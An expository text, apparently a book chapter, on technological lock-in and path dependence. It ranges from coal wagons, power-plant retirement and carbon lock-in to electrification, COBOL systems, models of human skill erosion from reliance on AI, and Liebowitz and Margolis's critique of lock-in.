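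Firms' incentives to make their products compatible do not reliably match the public interest. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a firm may build an adapter whose cost to society exceeds its benefit, because the firm ignores the profits its rivals lose. Firms may also fail to agree on a worthwhile common standard, because they ignore the part of the benefit that goes to customers. If the costs of compatibility are fixed, however, any move to full compatibility that raises the industry's total profits also benefits society.

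### What an organised switch requires

The cases of 1886 and 1967 show that even a very widespread standard can change within days once someone can organise the move. The organiser needs a clear alternative, a date, time to prepare, and enough authority or money to make people believe that the others will move too. A body that needs near-unanimous consent to act may take a very long time to decide because, as Farrell and Klemperer explain, a participant who gives way gains nothing until the others do too.

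Payments can persuade those who would lose from a switch to accept it. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a large firm may block a common standard that would benefit its customers and its smaller rival, because the firm would lose market share. It may do so even when the standard's total benefits exceed its costs. If the rival can pay the large firm part of its gains, the two may be able to agree.

Divided ownership can delay a switch, as it did with British coal wagons. In the early twentieth century many of the wagons were small and outdated, and the coal mines owned large numbers of them. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under the railways' control, with matching infrastructure, would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent a year. But the railways would have saved little until a large proportion of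 the old wagons had gone, and regulation required them either to carry those wagons at set rates or to pay their owners high compensation. The wagons were replaced only after the state nationalised both the railways and the mines following the Second World War. The historian Van Vleck defended the small wagons as a convenient way to deliver small loads, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from this.

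Coordination cannot remove the cost of changing. If each of the 100 users had to spend 3 on retraining, they would still gain 1 each by moving together. If retraining cost 5, they would each lose 1, however well they organised. Spain's railways, which use a broader gauge than France's, would also be costly to convert. Economic integration with the rest of Europe has made the difference in gauge more expensive, but Puffert reports that an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion has ruled out a change.

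## Sunk infrastructure and complementary investments

An owner who doesn't need to coordinate with anyone can still face conversion costs like those of Spain's railways. These costs depend on how much useful life the existing equipment has left and how much else the owner has built to fit it.

### When to replace old equipment

The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose a company has spent 50 million on a factory, needs another 30 million to finish it, and now expects the finished factory to be worth only 20 million. Finishing it would lose another 10 million, so the company should stop. A manager who continues to avoid wasting the first 50 million commits the fallacy.

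Keeping old equipment is often sensible, as the old locomotive example showed, even though it can look like the same mistake. It is rational to keep existing equipment as long as its operating cost is below the full cost of a replacement, which is the replacement's operating cost plus its purchase price spread over its life.

Suppose a factory's boiler costs 45 a year to run, and wear adds 1 to that each year. A new boiler costs 30 a year to run and 300 to buy. If it lasts 20 years and interest is 5 percent, the purchase price works out at about 24 a year, so the full cost is 54 a year. The owner should keep the old boiler for another nine years.

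A better boiler shortens the wait but may not justify immediate replacement. One with the same purchase price that costs 25 a year to run has a full cost of 49. Anyone fitting out a new factory would choose it over the model with a full cost of 54, but the owner of the old boiler should still wait four years. Replacing the old boiler today would make sense only if the new one's full cost were below 45.

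Scrap value and removal costs also affect the decision to replace the old boiler. If the owner could sell it, the interest on the proceeds is a cost of keeping it, but if the owner would have to pay to remove it, waiting saves the interest on that bill.

*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) draws the same distinction for electricity. Analysts often compare power stations by their levelized cost, which includes construction costs and so helps an investor decide whether to build. An owner deciding whether to close an existing station should count only the costs that closure would save, such as fuel, carbon permits and fixed operating costs.

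This rule can favour the dirtier plant. In Rhoden's figures, a gas-fired power station sells a megawatt-hour for 80 euros and spends 55 on fuel and about 11 on fixed costs. That leaves 14 euros to cover the 0.358 tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits, so it breaks even at a carbon price of about 39 euros a tonne. A station burning lignite (brown coal) emits almost three times as much, but its fuel costs only 2.3 euros, so it breaks even at about 63 euros a tonne.

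### Why firms enter late and leave late

Similar reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to enter or leave a market. Suppose a business costs 500 to set up, none of which the owner can recover, 100 a year to run and 200 to close, and that interest is 10 percent. If revenue will never change, a newcomer needs 100 a year to cover operating costs and 50 to cover interest on the entry cost, so it enters only if annual revenue is above 150. A firm already in the market leaves only if annual revenue is below 80, because its yearly loss then exceeds 20, the interest on the exit cost.

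At revenues between 80 and 150, whether a firm is in the market depends on its history. At a revenue of 120, a firm outside the market stays out. If revenue rises to 160, the firm enters, and it stays if revenue then drops back to 120. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a change persists after its cause has gone. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) includes market research, distribution networks and advertising among the typical costs of entry, and severance pay among the costs of exit.

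Uncertainty widens the range, because a firm that waits may learn whether entry is worthwhile. Suppose firms know next year's revenue, but the year after, revenue will permanently rise or fall by 40, with equal odds. If next year's revenue is 160, a newcomer that enters now can expect a profit of 100 in present value. If it waits a year, it can choose to enter only if revenue rises, which gives it an even chance of a profit of 500. That chance is worth about 227 today, so the newcomer should wait.

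An existing firm also has a reason to wait. At a revenue of 60 it loses 40 a year, and if it expected no change it would pay the 200 to close. If it stays another year it loses 40, but revenue is then equally likely to rise to 100, which ends the losses, or fall to 20, in which case the firm closes after all. The expected cost of staying is about 127 in present value, less than the 200 cost of closing now.

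| | Leaves below | Enters above |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue will not change | 80 | 150 |
| Revenue will rise or fall by 40 after a year | 47 | 183 |

Expected revenue is the same in both rows. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, solved the general problem, in which revenue keeps changing at random. He found that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small.

Firms do put up with losses for long periods, as Dixit (1992) points out in *Investment and Hysteresis*. This fits the theory, but it could also result from the sunk-cost fallacy, with managers persisting because they can't bear to admit a mistake. A better test is whether firms wait longer when the future is more uncertain, which the theory predicts and the sunk-cost fallacy alone does not.

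Rhoden's study shows how large the effect could be for power stations by modelling 850 European fossil-fuel stations whose owners decide every five years whether to keep them running or close them for good. If the carbon price can move 50 percent above or below its central level, the central price at which a hard-coal station should close rises from 41.9 to 46.9 euros a tonne. The increase for gas and lignite is about 11 percent. The average carbon price is the same with and without the uncertainty, so uncertainty alone causes the increase.

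The option to close temporarily matters much more. Rhoden cites an earlier study of a European coal station with ten years of life left. The study put the threshold at 162 euros if the owner could also shut the station down temporarily, and at 45.6 euros if the owner could only run it or close it permanently. An owner who can pause avoids most of the losses while keeping the chance to reopen.

All of Rhoden's thresholds are below the recent European carbon price of about 80 euros, so the model implies that every owner should close immediately. Owners have not done so, so the model must leave out something important. It omits temporary closure, payments for keeping capacity available, and the rise in electricity prices that mass closures would cause. Rhoden presents the figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

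### Carbon lock-in

Fossil-fuel energy is the best-measured case of lock-in through long-lived equipment. Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 for the way industrial economies become tied to these fuels. According to *Synergistic impacts of low-carbon city pilot policy and information consumption pilot policy*, fossil-fuel technologies improve as they mature, governments write rules that suit them, and people form habits around them. Each of these makes the others harder to change.

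The equipment is easier to measure than the rules or habits. Researchers estimate its committed emissions, the carbon dioxide it will release if its owners keep running it as they have until the end of its normal life. A power station that emits 4 million tonnes a year and is 11 years into a 40-year life has committed emissions of 116 million tonnes.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, made this calculation for the world as of 2018. They had data on individual power stations and on Chinese cement kilns and blast furnaces, and they used sales figures to estimate the age of the world's vehicles. Where they lacked data, as for most industry outside China, they assumed equipment had the same age pattern as local power stations. They assumed power stations last 40 years and cars 15.

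The total came to 658 billion tonnes. Power stations planned or under construction would add 188 billion, bringing it to 846 billion. At the time, the estimated budget for a 50 to 66 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C was 420 to 580 billion tonnes, so emissions from existing equipment alone would exceed it.

| Existing equipment | Committed emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 358 |
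| Industry | 162 |
| Transport | 64 |
| Homes and commercial buildings | 60 |

Road vehicles and industry emitted similar amounts each year, but vehicles wear out much sooner, so they accounted for far less of the committed emissions. The age of infrastructure also explains much of the difference between countries. The average coal station was about 11 years old in China and almost 40 in the United States. China accounted for 41 percent of all committed emissions.

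These totals depend heavily on how long and how hard owners run their equipment. Lengthening or shortening the lives of power stations and industrial plants by five years changes the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. The world total would be around 200 billion tonnes if those plants lasted 20 years and ran at 20 percent of capacity, and almost 1,500 billion if they lasted 60 years and ran at 80 percent.

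Researchers disagree about the normal life of a coal station. Tong and colleagues found that retired coal units had lasted 35.9 years on average, while *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* gives a historical average of about 50 years. An average over retired units excludes old units still running, so it can understate how long stations last. The second study estimates that owners would have to retire coal stations at 35 years to limit warming to 2 °C, and at 20 years for 1.5 °C.

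*Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* uses a machine-learning model to predict that coal plants will retire at an average age of 33. On that forecast, the plants expected to be operating in 2025 would emit another 114.5 billion tonnes of CO2, 38 percent less than if they ran to their planned retirement or to 40 years. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* estimates the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 170 billion tonnes. The plants would therefore use about two thirds of that budget if they retired at the forecast ages, and would exceed it if they ran to the later ages.

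A new power station does not have to run at full capacity. *The world is using less coal, even as it builds more* (Global Energy Monitor, 2026) reports that the world's coal power capacity grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, while the electricity it generated fell by 0.6 percent. *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that capacity in China grew by 6 percent and output fell by 1.2 percent. If this continues, calculations that assume historical rates of use will overstate emissions.

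### Paying owners to close early

A power station with years of useful life left can still close if someone compensates its owner. In 2020, in its first auction for closing hard-coal stations, the German government agreed to pay about 317 million euros to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity. One winning bid was for the Moorburg station in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015.

Tong and colleagues' figures suggest that such payments would prevent the most emissions per dollar at power stations and industrial plants. These accounted for 519 of the 658 billion tonnes of future carbon dioxide, but only about 5 of the 22 trillion dollars that all the emitting equipment was worth. That is roughly 10 dollars of equipment per tonne, though closing the plants would cost more because somebody would also have to build replacements. Cars and other transport equipment would cost much more per tonne, with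 about two thirds of the asset value and less than a tenth of the emissions.

Retirements can also be delayed. Nearly 70 percent of the coal units due to retire worldwide in 2025 did not, according to Lempriere. In the European Union, governments had postponed closures after the energy crisis of 2022–23. Countries are keeping old coal stations "as a form of system insurance", in the words of Global Energy Monitor, quoted in E&E News' *The world is using coal as a cushion*. This resembles the firm that stays open at a loss in case conditions improve, except that a government is guarding against a shortage. Europe's stations have also been running less, and their output is more than 40 percent below its 2022 level.

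In the United States, the government stopped owners from closing coal stations. The EIA, the federal agency for energy statistics, had expected 8.0 gigawatts of coal capacity to retire in 2025, but only 2.6 gigawatts did, after the Department of Energy issued emergency orders. The replacement rule cannot explain this, since the owners had already decided that closing was worthwhile. This case is closer to the part of Unruh's theory about rules and institutions.

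### When one part cannot change alone

The boiler example assumed that a new boiler would fit into the old factory. Often the owner has also made complementary investments, which are worth most when used with a particular technology. These can include buildings, software, training and the way people organise their work. Replacing the main technology may then mean replacing all of them.

Suppose a factory owner is considering electric motors and a new building designed around them. The gains below are present values.

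| Change | Cost | Gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors in the old building | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| New building with the old steam engine | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| New building with motors | 70 | 100 | +30 |

The two changes are profitable only if made together. An owner who tries one at a time will stop after the first, and an owner who can borrow only 50 cannot make both. The decision is much easier if the old building has to be replaced anyway, because the owner must then spend 50 on a new one, and another 20 for motors raises the gain from 30 to 100.

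### Electric motors in old factories

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes this problem in American manufacturing. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place the machines within reach of the shafts, and often built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short.

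Many of the first factories to electrify kept most of this arrangement. They used an electric motor to turn the shafts for a group of machines, which saved some energy but left the building and layout unchanged. The larger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others.

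American factories took decades to electrify. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of their mechanical power, and it took about another twenty years to reach half. Paul David's main explanation is that it did not pay to scrap serviceable factories built for steam or water power. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, were among the first to electrify because they were building new factories anyway.

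David also found that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The timing fits his explanation, but old buildings were only one cause of the delay. Electricity from central power stations became cheaper in the second half of the 1910s, and engineers and architects needed time to learn how to design electric factories.

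### Mainframes and COBOL

Companies faced a similar problem with computers. By the early 1990s, many could replace a mainframe (a large central computer) with a network of smaller machines that provided much cheaper computing power. In *Technical Progress and Co-Invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein used survey data on American sites with large computers to study which sites switched.

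Engineering and scientific users tended to move early, while organisations with large, complex business systems tended to wait, even where they stood to gain a lot. Bresnahan and Greenstein attribute this to the cost of what they call co-invention, the work users have to do themselves to make a new technology useful. A bank could buy the new machines from a supplier, but it had to work out for itself how to redesign its programs and procedures around them. The early networks were also less suited to heavy business processing, which may explain some of the delay.

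Software can outlast many generations of the machines it runs on. COBOL, a programming language for business, dates from 1959, and organisations still use programs written in it decades ago. Mainframe makers helped keep these programs in use by designing new machines that could run them. When a computer wore out, its owner could buy a faster one and keep the software, much as a railway buys new wagons to fit its old track.

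In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office identified the ten federal computer systems most in need of modernisation. They were between about 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. One was a 46-year-old Department of Education system that used COBOL to process student aid applications.

An old program is hard to replace because its owners have been adding to it for years. A payroll system may reflect every tax change and union agreement since the 1970s, and the code may be the only complete record of them. Other systems also depend on its output. To replace it, programmers must work out what it does, reproduce the parts that still matter and check every connection to other systems, all while the old system continues to run the payroll.

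Organisations do manage to replace core systems. Reuters reported in 2017 that Commonwealth Bank of Australia had replaced its core banking system over five years, at a cost of more than 1 billion Australian dollars. This case gives an idea of the cost for a large, well-funded organisation, but it is little evidence of how often such projects fail.

A system's age is also weak evidence that it works badly. When New Jersey's unemployment system struggled with a surge of claims in 2020, the governor appealed for COBOL programmers. The historian Mar Hicks argues in *Built to Last* (2020) that the failures came from the newer Java website where people filed claims, not from the COBOL programs behind it. Some old software survives because it does its job and a replacement would offer little improvement.

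### Costs that shrink and costs that grow

As equipment ages, its owner loses less by giving it up. A boiler with one year of life left is worth little, and a power station's committed emissions fall with every year it runs. But complementary investments can become more expensive to abandon over the same period, as people write more software for the equipment and train more staff to use it.

Suppose a company buys a computer for 100, and the computer loses 10 in value each year until it wears out. Each year the company also adds software that would cost 4 to rebuild for another kind of machine. The cost of switching is the computer's remaining value plus the cost of rebuilding the software.

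| Time | Remaining value of computer | Cost of rebuilding software | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Year 5 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Year 10, before buying a new computer | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Year 10, after buying a new computer | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Year 20, before buying another | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Leaving is cheapest just before the company replaces its computer, but it costs twice as much at the second replacement as at the first. If the company added software worth 15 a year instead of 4, the cost of leaving would rise from the start, even as the computer wore out.

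## When using a technology erodes the skill to work without it

People who do a task with a tool get less practice at doing it unaided, so the longer they use the tool, the worse they would perform without it. This makes the tool harder to give up, much as a company that keeps adding software to its computers finds it more expensive to switch to a different system. The loss of skill is easier to overlook, though, because it doesn't affect people's work while they keep using the tool.

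Losing the skill mainly makes it harder to stop using the technology altogether. An analyst who can no longer write a report unaided can still switch from one AI system to a competitor's.

### A model of fading skill

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person does a task either alone or with AI. Working alone yields a benefit equal to the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1 (an expert). Working with AI yields a fixed benefit b, whatever the person's skill. Skill grows towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with reliance on AI.

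One unit of time in the model is how long people go before reconsidering the way they work, and Lambiotte uses a week as an example. At the default rate of 0.2 a week, an expert who starts relying on AI keeps 37 percent of that skill after five weeks. Someone who starts with no skill and practises for five weeks reaches 63 percent.

Each person who reconsiders looks at one colleague chosen at random. If that colleague works the other way, the person copies them with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in pay. People see what the colleague earns but not what they themselves would earn after switching, so someone with no skill may copy an expert and start out earning nothing.

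Suppose b is 0.6 and someone gives up AI for good. This person earns less than AI-assisted work would pay until enough skill returns. The last column shows the total shortfall in weeks of an expert's pay.

| Weeks of AI use | Skill left | Weeks until unaided pay reaches 0.6 | Pay lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 1.11 |

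The loss from giving up AI grows with use, then levels off once there is little skill left to lose. It is also fairly small, and even someone with no skill left would be better off overall about 11 weeks after giving up AI, because they would eventually become an expert and earn 1 instead of 0.6. A patient person would therefore give it up. People in the model keep using AI because they copy whatever earns more now, so both short-sightedness and lost skill lock them in. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), which presents a related model, also assumes that users ignore the long-term effect on their skill, and cites evidence that people do use AI this way.

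### Why a population adopts at one point and returns at another

At first, all the experts in a population work alone and earn 1. Then one tries AI and earns b. If b is below 1, AI use dies out because colleagues are less likely to copy the AI user than the AI user is to copy them. If b is above 1, AI use spreads. How fast skills fade makes no difference, because the experts deciding whether to copy have not lost any skill yet.

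Now suppose everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill to work without it. Lambiotte calls a person who stops using AI a holdout. The holdout earns nothing at first, then more as skill returns, but may go back to AI at any time. Anyone who copies the holdout also starts with no skill. Unaided work spreads only if, on average, more than one person copies each holdout before the holdout goes back to AI.

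A holdout's chances of being copied and of giving up both depend on the difference between their skill and b. Lambiotte shows that holdouts win over more than one person each if their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b. With b at 0.6, that average is about 0.26, and each holdout wins over about 0.57 others. With b at 0.2, holdouts last longer and their average skill is about 0.36, so each wins over about 1.3 others and the population returns to unaided work.

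With the default settings, the dividing line is at 0.32. A simple case gives nearly the same figure. If pay had almost no influence on copying, a holdout surrounded by AI users would have a 50 percent chance of giving up each week. Average skill while holding out would then be the learning rate divided by the sum of the learning and giving-up rates, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The actual dividing line is slightly higher because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest.

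When b is between 0.32 and 1, experts keep working alone, while a population that already relies on AI keeps using it. This is hysteresis, as with firms that enter a market at one level of revenue and leave at a lower one. Without skill loss, the population would adopt AI when b rose above 1 and return to working alone when b fell below 1.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a comparable result for a class of financial-market models. In these models, a market tips into uniform reliance on AI and recovers from it at the same point, unless using AI degrades human skill. The paper notes that models outside the class can produce a gap between the two points in other ways, such as through balance sheets that adjust slowly.

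### The speed of relearning and the speed of forgetting

The threshold for returning depends on how quickly people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, holdouts regain more skill before they give up, and the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI has to lose less of its advantage before people abandon it. The speed of forgetting does not affect this threshold, because in a fully reliant population everyone has already lost the skill.

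While a population is still divided between AI users and non-users, the speed of forgetting affects how easily it tips into full reliance. With b at 0.6, and once skills have had time to adjust, the population tips when AI users exceed 59 percent. If people forget half as fast, the tipping point is 71 percent, and if they forget twice as fast, it is 48 percent. The faster people forget, the less skilled the remaining non-users are, because many of them have recently used AI themselves.

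Different measures would change these two rates. Lambiotte suggests that training for people who return to unaided work would raise the threshold for returning. Tools that keep their users mentally engaged would slow forgetting. This would make it harder to tip a population into reliance but would not help a fully reliant population return to unaided work.

### How a temporary advantage can last

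Lambiotte also tested whether a temporary boost to AI, such as a period of low prices, could have a permanent effect. In this test, people made 2 percent of their decisions at random, so that somebody was always trying the other way of working. These random choices narrow the range in which both states persist to between 0.48 and 0.82.

The population began with few AI users and b at 0.6. Lambiotte raised b to 1.2 for a limited time, then returned it to 0.6, and ran 20 simulations of 10,000 people for each duration. After a boost of 15 time units, every population went back to low AI use. After a boost of 16 units, 30 percent of the populations stayed at high use, and after 17 or more, all of them did. If people reconsider weekly, the critical duration is about four months.

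This result is sharp partly because of the settings. When only 0.5 percent of decisions are random, the critical duration rises to about 24 time units and varies more between runs, because AI use takes longer to spread from a smaller group. Slower forgetting also lengthens it. At a quarter of the default rate, the boost has to last about 37 units.

Lambiotte did not calibrate any part of the model against data, so the week and the four months are illustrations. The experiment shows that a temporary advantage could have a lasting effect, but a government or company cannot use it to work out how long a real price cut would have to last.

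### Who still has the skill

Whether a population can return to unaided work depends on how skill is divided between AI users and non-users, not only on average skill. For example, two populations could each have 70 percent AI users, a b of 0.6 and an average skill of 0.6. In the first, all the non-users and 43 percent of the AI users are experts. In the second, 40 percent of the non-users and 69 percent of the AI users are experts. By the boundary Lambiotte fitted to simulations, the first population returns to unaided work and the second ends up fully reliant on AI.

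People copy visible success, so a skilled non-user, who earns more than an AI user, attracts imitators. An expert who uses AI earns the same as any other user, which hides their skill, and that skill is also fading. In this example, a unit of skill influences the outcome about three times as much if a non-user has it. Skilled AI users still help, because those who stop using AI bring their remaining skill with them.

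A survey of how many people use AI and how well they work on average could therefore fail to show whether a population could return to working without it. The survey would also need to measure separately how well users and non-users work without AI.

### When AI becomes less useful as others adopt it

Lambiotte adds crowding to the basic model, so AI-assisted work is worth less as more people produce similar work with the same tools. An AI-written advertisement may stand out when few others use AI, but not when everyone does.

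Crowding subtracts c from the payoff when everybody uses AI. It raises the threshold for returning by c but does not change the threshold for adoption, because the first user has no crowd to compete with. If c is 0.3, for example, a reliant population returns once b falls below 0.62 instead of 0.32. If c is greater than about 0.68, the threshold for returning is above 1 and lock-in disappears. In that case, when b is between the two thresholds, some people use AI while others work alone.

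Crowding therefore works against the increasing returns described earlier. Network effects would work the other way, but the model does not include them.

The basic model's assumption that an expert and a complete novice do equally well with AI matters at least as much. Lambiotte also tried a version in which expertise adds to the quality of AI-assisted work. With mild crowding and some random choice, the range of b in which both states persist is 0.24 wide if expertise adds nothing, but only 0.05 wide if being an expert adds 0.4 to the payoff of using AI. Lock-in through lost skill is thus much less likely in jobs where people need expertise to use AI well.

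### Other models of reliance on AI

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows that skill loss and crowding have opposing effects, and that treating everyone as having average skill exaggerates lock-in. In one example, that assumption gives two stable states for values of b between 0.33 and 0.92. When the model tracks each person's skill, and people keep to one way of working for about as long as skills take to change, the range narrows to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who work without AI stay more skilled than average, so unaided work remains worthwhile.

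When people rarely change how they work, lock-in is weaker but skill is more unequal. Frigerio and colleagues compare populations in which 40 percent of people use AI and average skill is 0.6. Most people have middling skill if they often change how they work, but most are either experts or almost helpless without AI if they rarely do.

More varied output from AI systems may be worth having, but the model implies that it also makes reliance harder to reverse. When AI systems produce more varied work, users crowd one another less. In one example, this barely changes the point at which people adopt AI, but lowers the point at which they give it up from 0.79 to 0.65.

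*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a bleaker model, in which the population has one level of capability and delegates one share of its work to AI. In the simulations, the population's capability stays above 0.8 as long as AI's capability is below 0.8 on the same scale, but drops to 0.16 when AI's capability reaches 0.9. The paper describes the state of reliance on AI as practically irreversible.

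Park and colleagues disagree with Lambiotte because they make a different assumption about how beginners learn. In Lambiotte's model, people with no skill learn fastest because they have the most to gain. Park and colleagues assume that learning builds on existing skill, so a population that has lost nearly all of it relearns very slowly at first. Each assumption is plausible for some tasks. A person can relearn mental arithmetic from a book, but a surgeon needs to learn from other surgeons.

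Even under the second assumption, relearning speeds up as it proceeds. Park and colleagues found that cutting the initial capacity to relearn by a factor of 25 made recovery only 2.8 times slower. Their claim that society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation therefore depends on learning being very slow throughout, not just at the start. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not a sudden threshold.

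*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) draws on epidemiology to model how people move between not using language models, using them and depending on them persistently. The model produces tipping points and lock-in. As remedies, the paper proposes slowing the spread of use and making it easier for people to stop.

In all of these models, lost skill can make reliance on AI self-reinforcing. This shared result is weak evidence that the same thing happens in the real world, because every model includes a mechanism by which use leads to dependence.

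### When nobody checks the output

People may also lose the ability to judge AI's work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to this problem. Hila keeps Arthur's r for each past adopter, but replaces the fixed part of the payoff with the quality of the result divided by the effort of getting it:

U(n) = P(n) / C + r·n

Here n is the number of users, P(n) is quality and C is effort. Quality may improve at first, but it falls beyond some number of users, because undetected errors spread and people get worse at spotting errors.

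Suppose that beyond this point each new user lowers quality by 0.2, C is 1 and r is 0.3. Each new user then makes everybody's work worse but raises the payoff of joining by 0.1. People could keep adopting AI for a long time while the results get worse.

Hila describes the choice of whether to check AI's work as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not checking, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all check than if none do. Suppose two colleagues get 3 each if both check and 2 each if neither does. If only one checks, that one gets 1 and the other gets 4.

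The two colleagues would be tempted to stop checking even after agreeing to check, unlike the 100 users of an old standard, who only needed a way to move together. A one-off agreement is not enough, so Hila looks to lasting rules, such as audits and requirements to disclose how people used AI. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how quickly quality falls or whether it has begun to fall.

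### Do people actually lose skill?

The models are based on the assumption that experienced people get worse at working alone after relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this in an observational study of doctors at several medical centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A standard measure of doctors' skill at colonoscopy is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

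Park and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists. After 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, their adenoma detection rate without AI was 21 percent lower in relative terms. For example, a doctor who used to find adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients would find them in about 24.

The finding is important because these were experienced doctors doing their normal work, not students learning a new task. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in their patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Nineteen doctors is also a small sample for drawing conclusions about other professions.

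The result also suggests much slower forgetting than Lambiotte assumed. A fall of 21 percent in 12 weeks is about 2 percent a week, a tenth of the model's default rate. Lambiotte's formula for the critical duration of a temporary advantage would then give about 79 weeks instead of 16. This estimate is rough because it applies the formula well outside the range Lambiotte tested and treats the detection rate as a direct measure of skill.

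A fall in detection doesn't show how quickly the doctors would regain their skill with practice. In Lambiotte's model, that rate determines whether a reliant population can return to working without the technology. To measure it, researchers would have to keep testing the doctors after taking the AI away.

Experiments on learning give more direct evidence of cause and effect, but they address a different question. Park and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than others on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the difference. These students may have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help with mathematics and reading could reduce later unaided performance.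 They add that these short-term effects do not establish a lasting loss.

Park and colleagues convert several results of this kind into rates of forgetting, but some conversions are doubtful. For example, 38 percent of airline pilots failed certain awareness tasks in a simulator, which the paper treats as a 38 percent loss of capability. Each rate also comes from a single measurement, so the model was bound to fit it. Their larger test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet access as a proxy for delegation. Scores fell more where internet access was higher, but Park and colleagues accept that this does not prove cause, and for most of the period people could not yet delegate to generative AI.

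### Keeping people in practice

An organisation can keep some of its staff working without AI, or have everyone do so some of the time.

Keeping a group of practised non-users preserves skill where it has the most influence in Lambiotte's model, because they show others what unaided work can achieve. People who rely on the technology would then have experts to copy instead of beginners. But they would still start with little skill themselves and might soon give up. Experts who can also teach would be more useful, because faster relearning raises the threshold for returning.

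In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, regular practice for everyone can keep AI users' skill from falling below a certain level, so that anyone who gives up AI starts with some skill instead of none. In their example with persistent choices, lock-in disappears if AI users keep at least about 47 percent of an expert's skill. The threshold is about 73 percent if people change how they work too often for their skills to adjust.

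Park and colleagues simulated how much practice this might take when AI's capability is 0.9:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10 percent | 0.218 |
| 20 percent | 0.305 |
| 30 percent | 0.418 |
| 40 percent | 0.528 |

In this model, requiring people to work without the technology one working day in five leaves their capability 92 percent higher than having no requirement, but still below a third of full capability. Keeping about half takes two days in five.

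People who practice working without AI give up its help while they do so. Aviation already accepts some of this loss. The US aviation regulator recommends that pilots fly manually more often in the less busy phases of a flight, so that they can still do it when the automation fails.

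## Do markets get stuck with worse technologies?

A technology can be expensive to leave and still be the best one available. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history influences which technologies people use, but they doubt that markets often keep one that people know to be worse. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine, they complained that a legal brief in the Microsoft antitrust case had relied on lock-in arguments, including the QWERTY story.

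### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis classify outcomes by whether anyone could have done better. They illustrate the classes with imaginary versions of the contest between VHS and Betamax, two incompatible video cassette formats of the 1970s.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. If the two formats had been equally good, one could have won by chance without leaving anyone worse off.

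Second-degree path dependence occurs when people later regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Suppose buyers had settled on VHS before anyone could tell that Betamax would become much better. They might wish they had chosen Betamax, but nobody could have known to recommend it at the time.

Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake. Somebody knew about a better path or could have found it, and people could feasibly have taken it, but they did not. This would have happened if most buyers had preferred Betamax but bought VHS because they didn't know that others preferred Betamax too.

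Liebowitz and Margolis consider only avoidable mistakes to be market failures, and they count the cost of organising a change when judging whether it is feasible. The 100 users of an old standard in the earlier example would gain 400 in total by moving together. If somebody could organise the move for 300, staying would be an avoidable mistake. If organising it cost 500, Liebowitz and Margolis would say the users were right to stay.

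### How people can profit from preventing mistakes

In Arthur's market of identical buyers, everyone chooses technology A, although B would be better for a large market. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if nobody knows this, the mistake is unavoidable. If someone does know, they could buy the rights to B while they are cheap, recruit users and keep some of the gain. For the market to make an avoidable mistake, someone must therefore know enough to choose correctly but pass up the profit, while buyers know little beyond what the next adopter will get.

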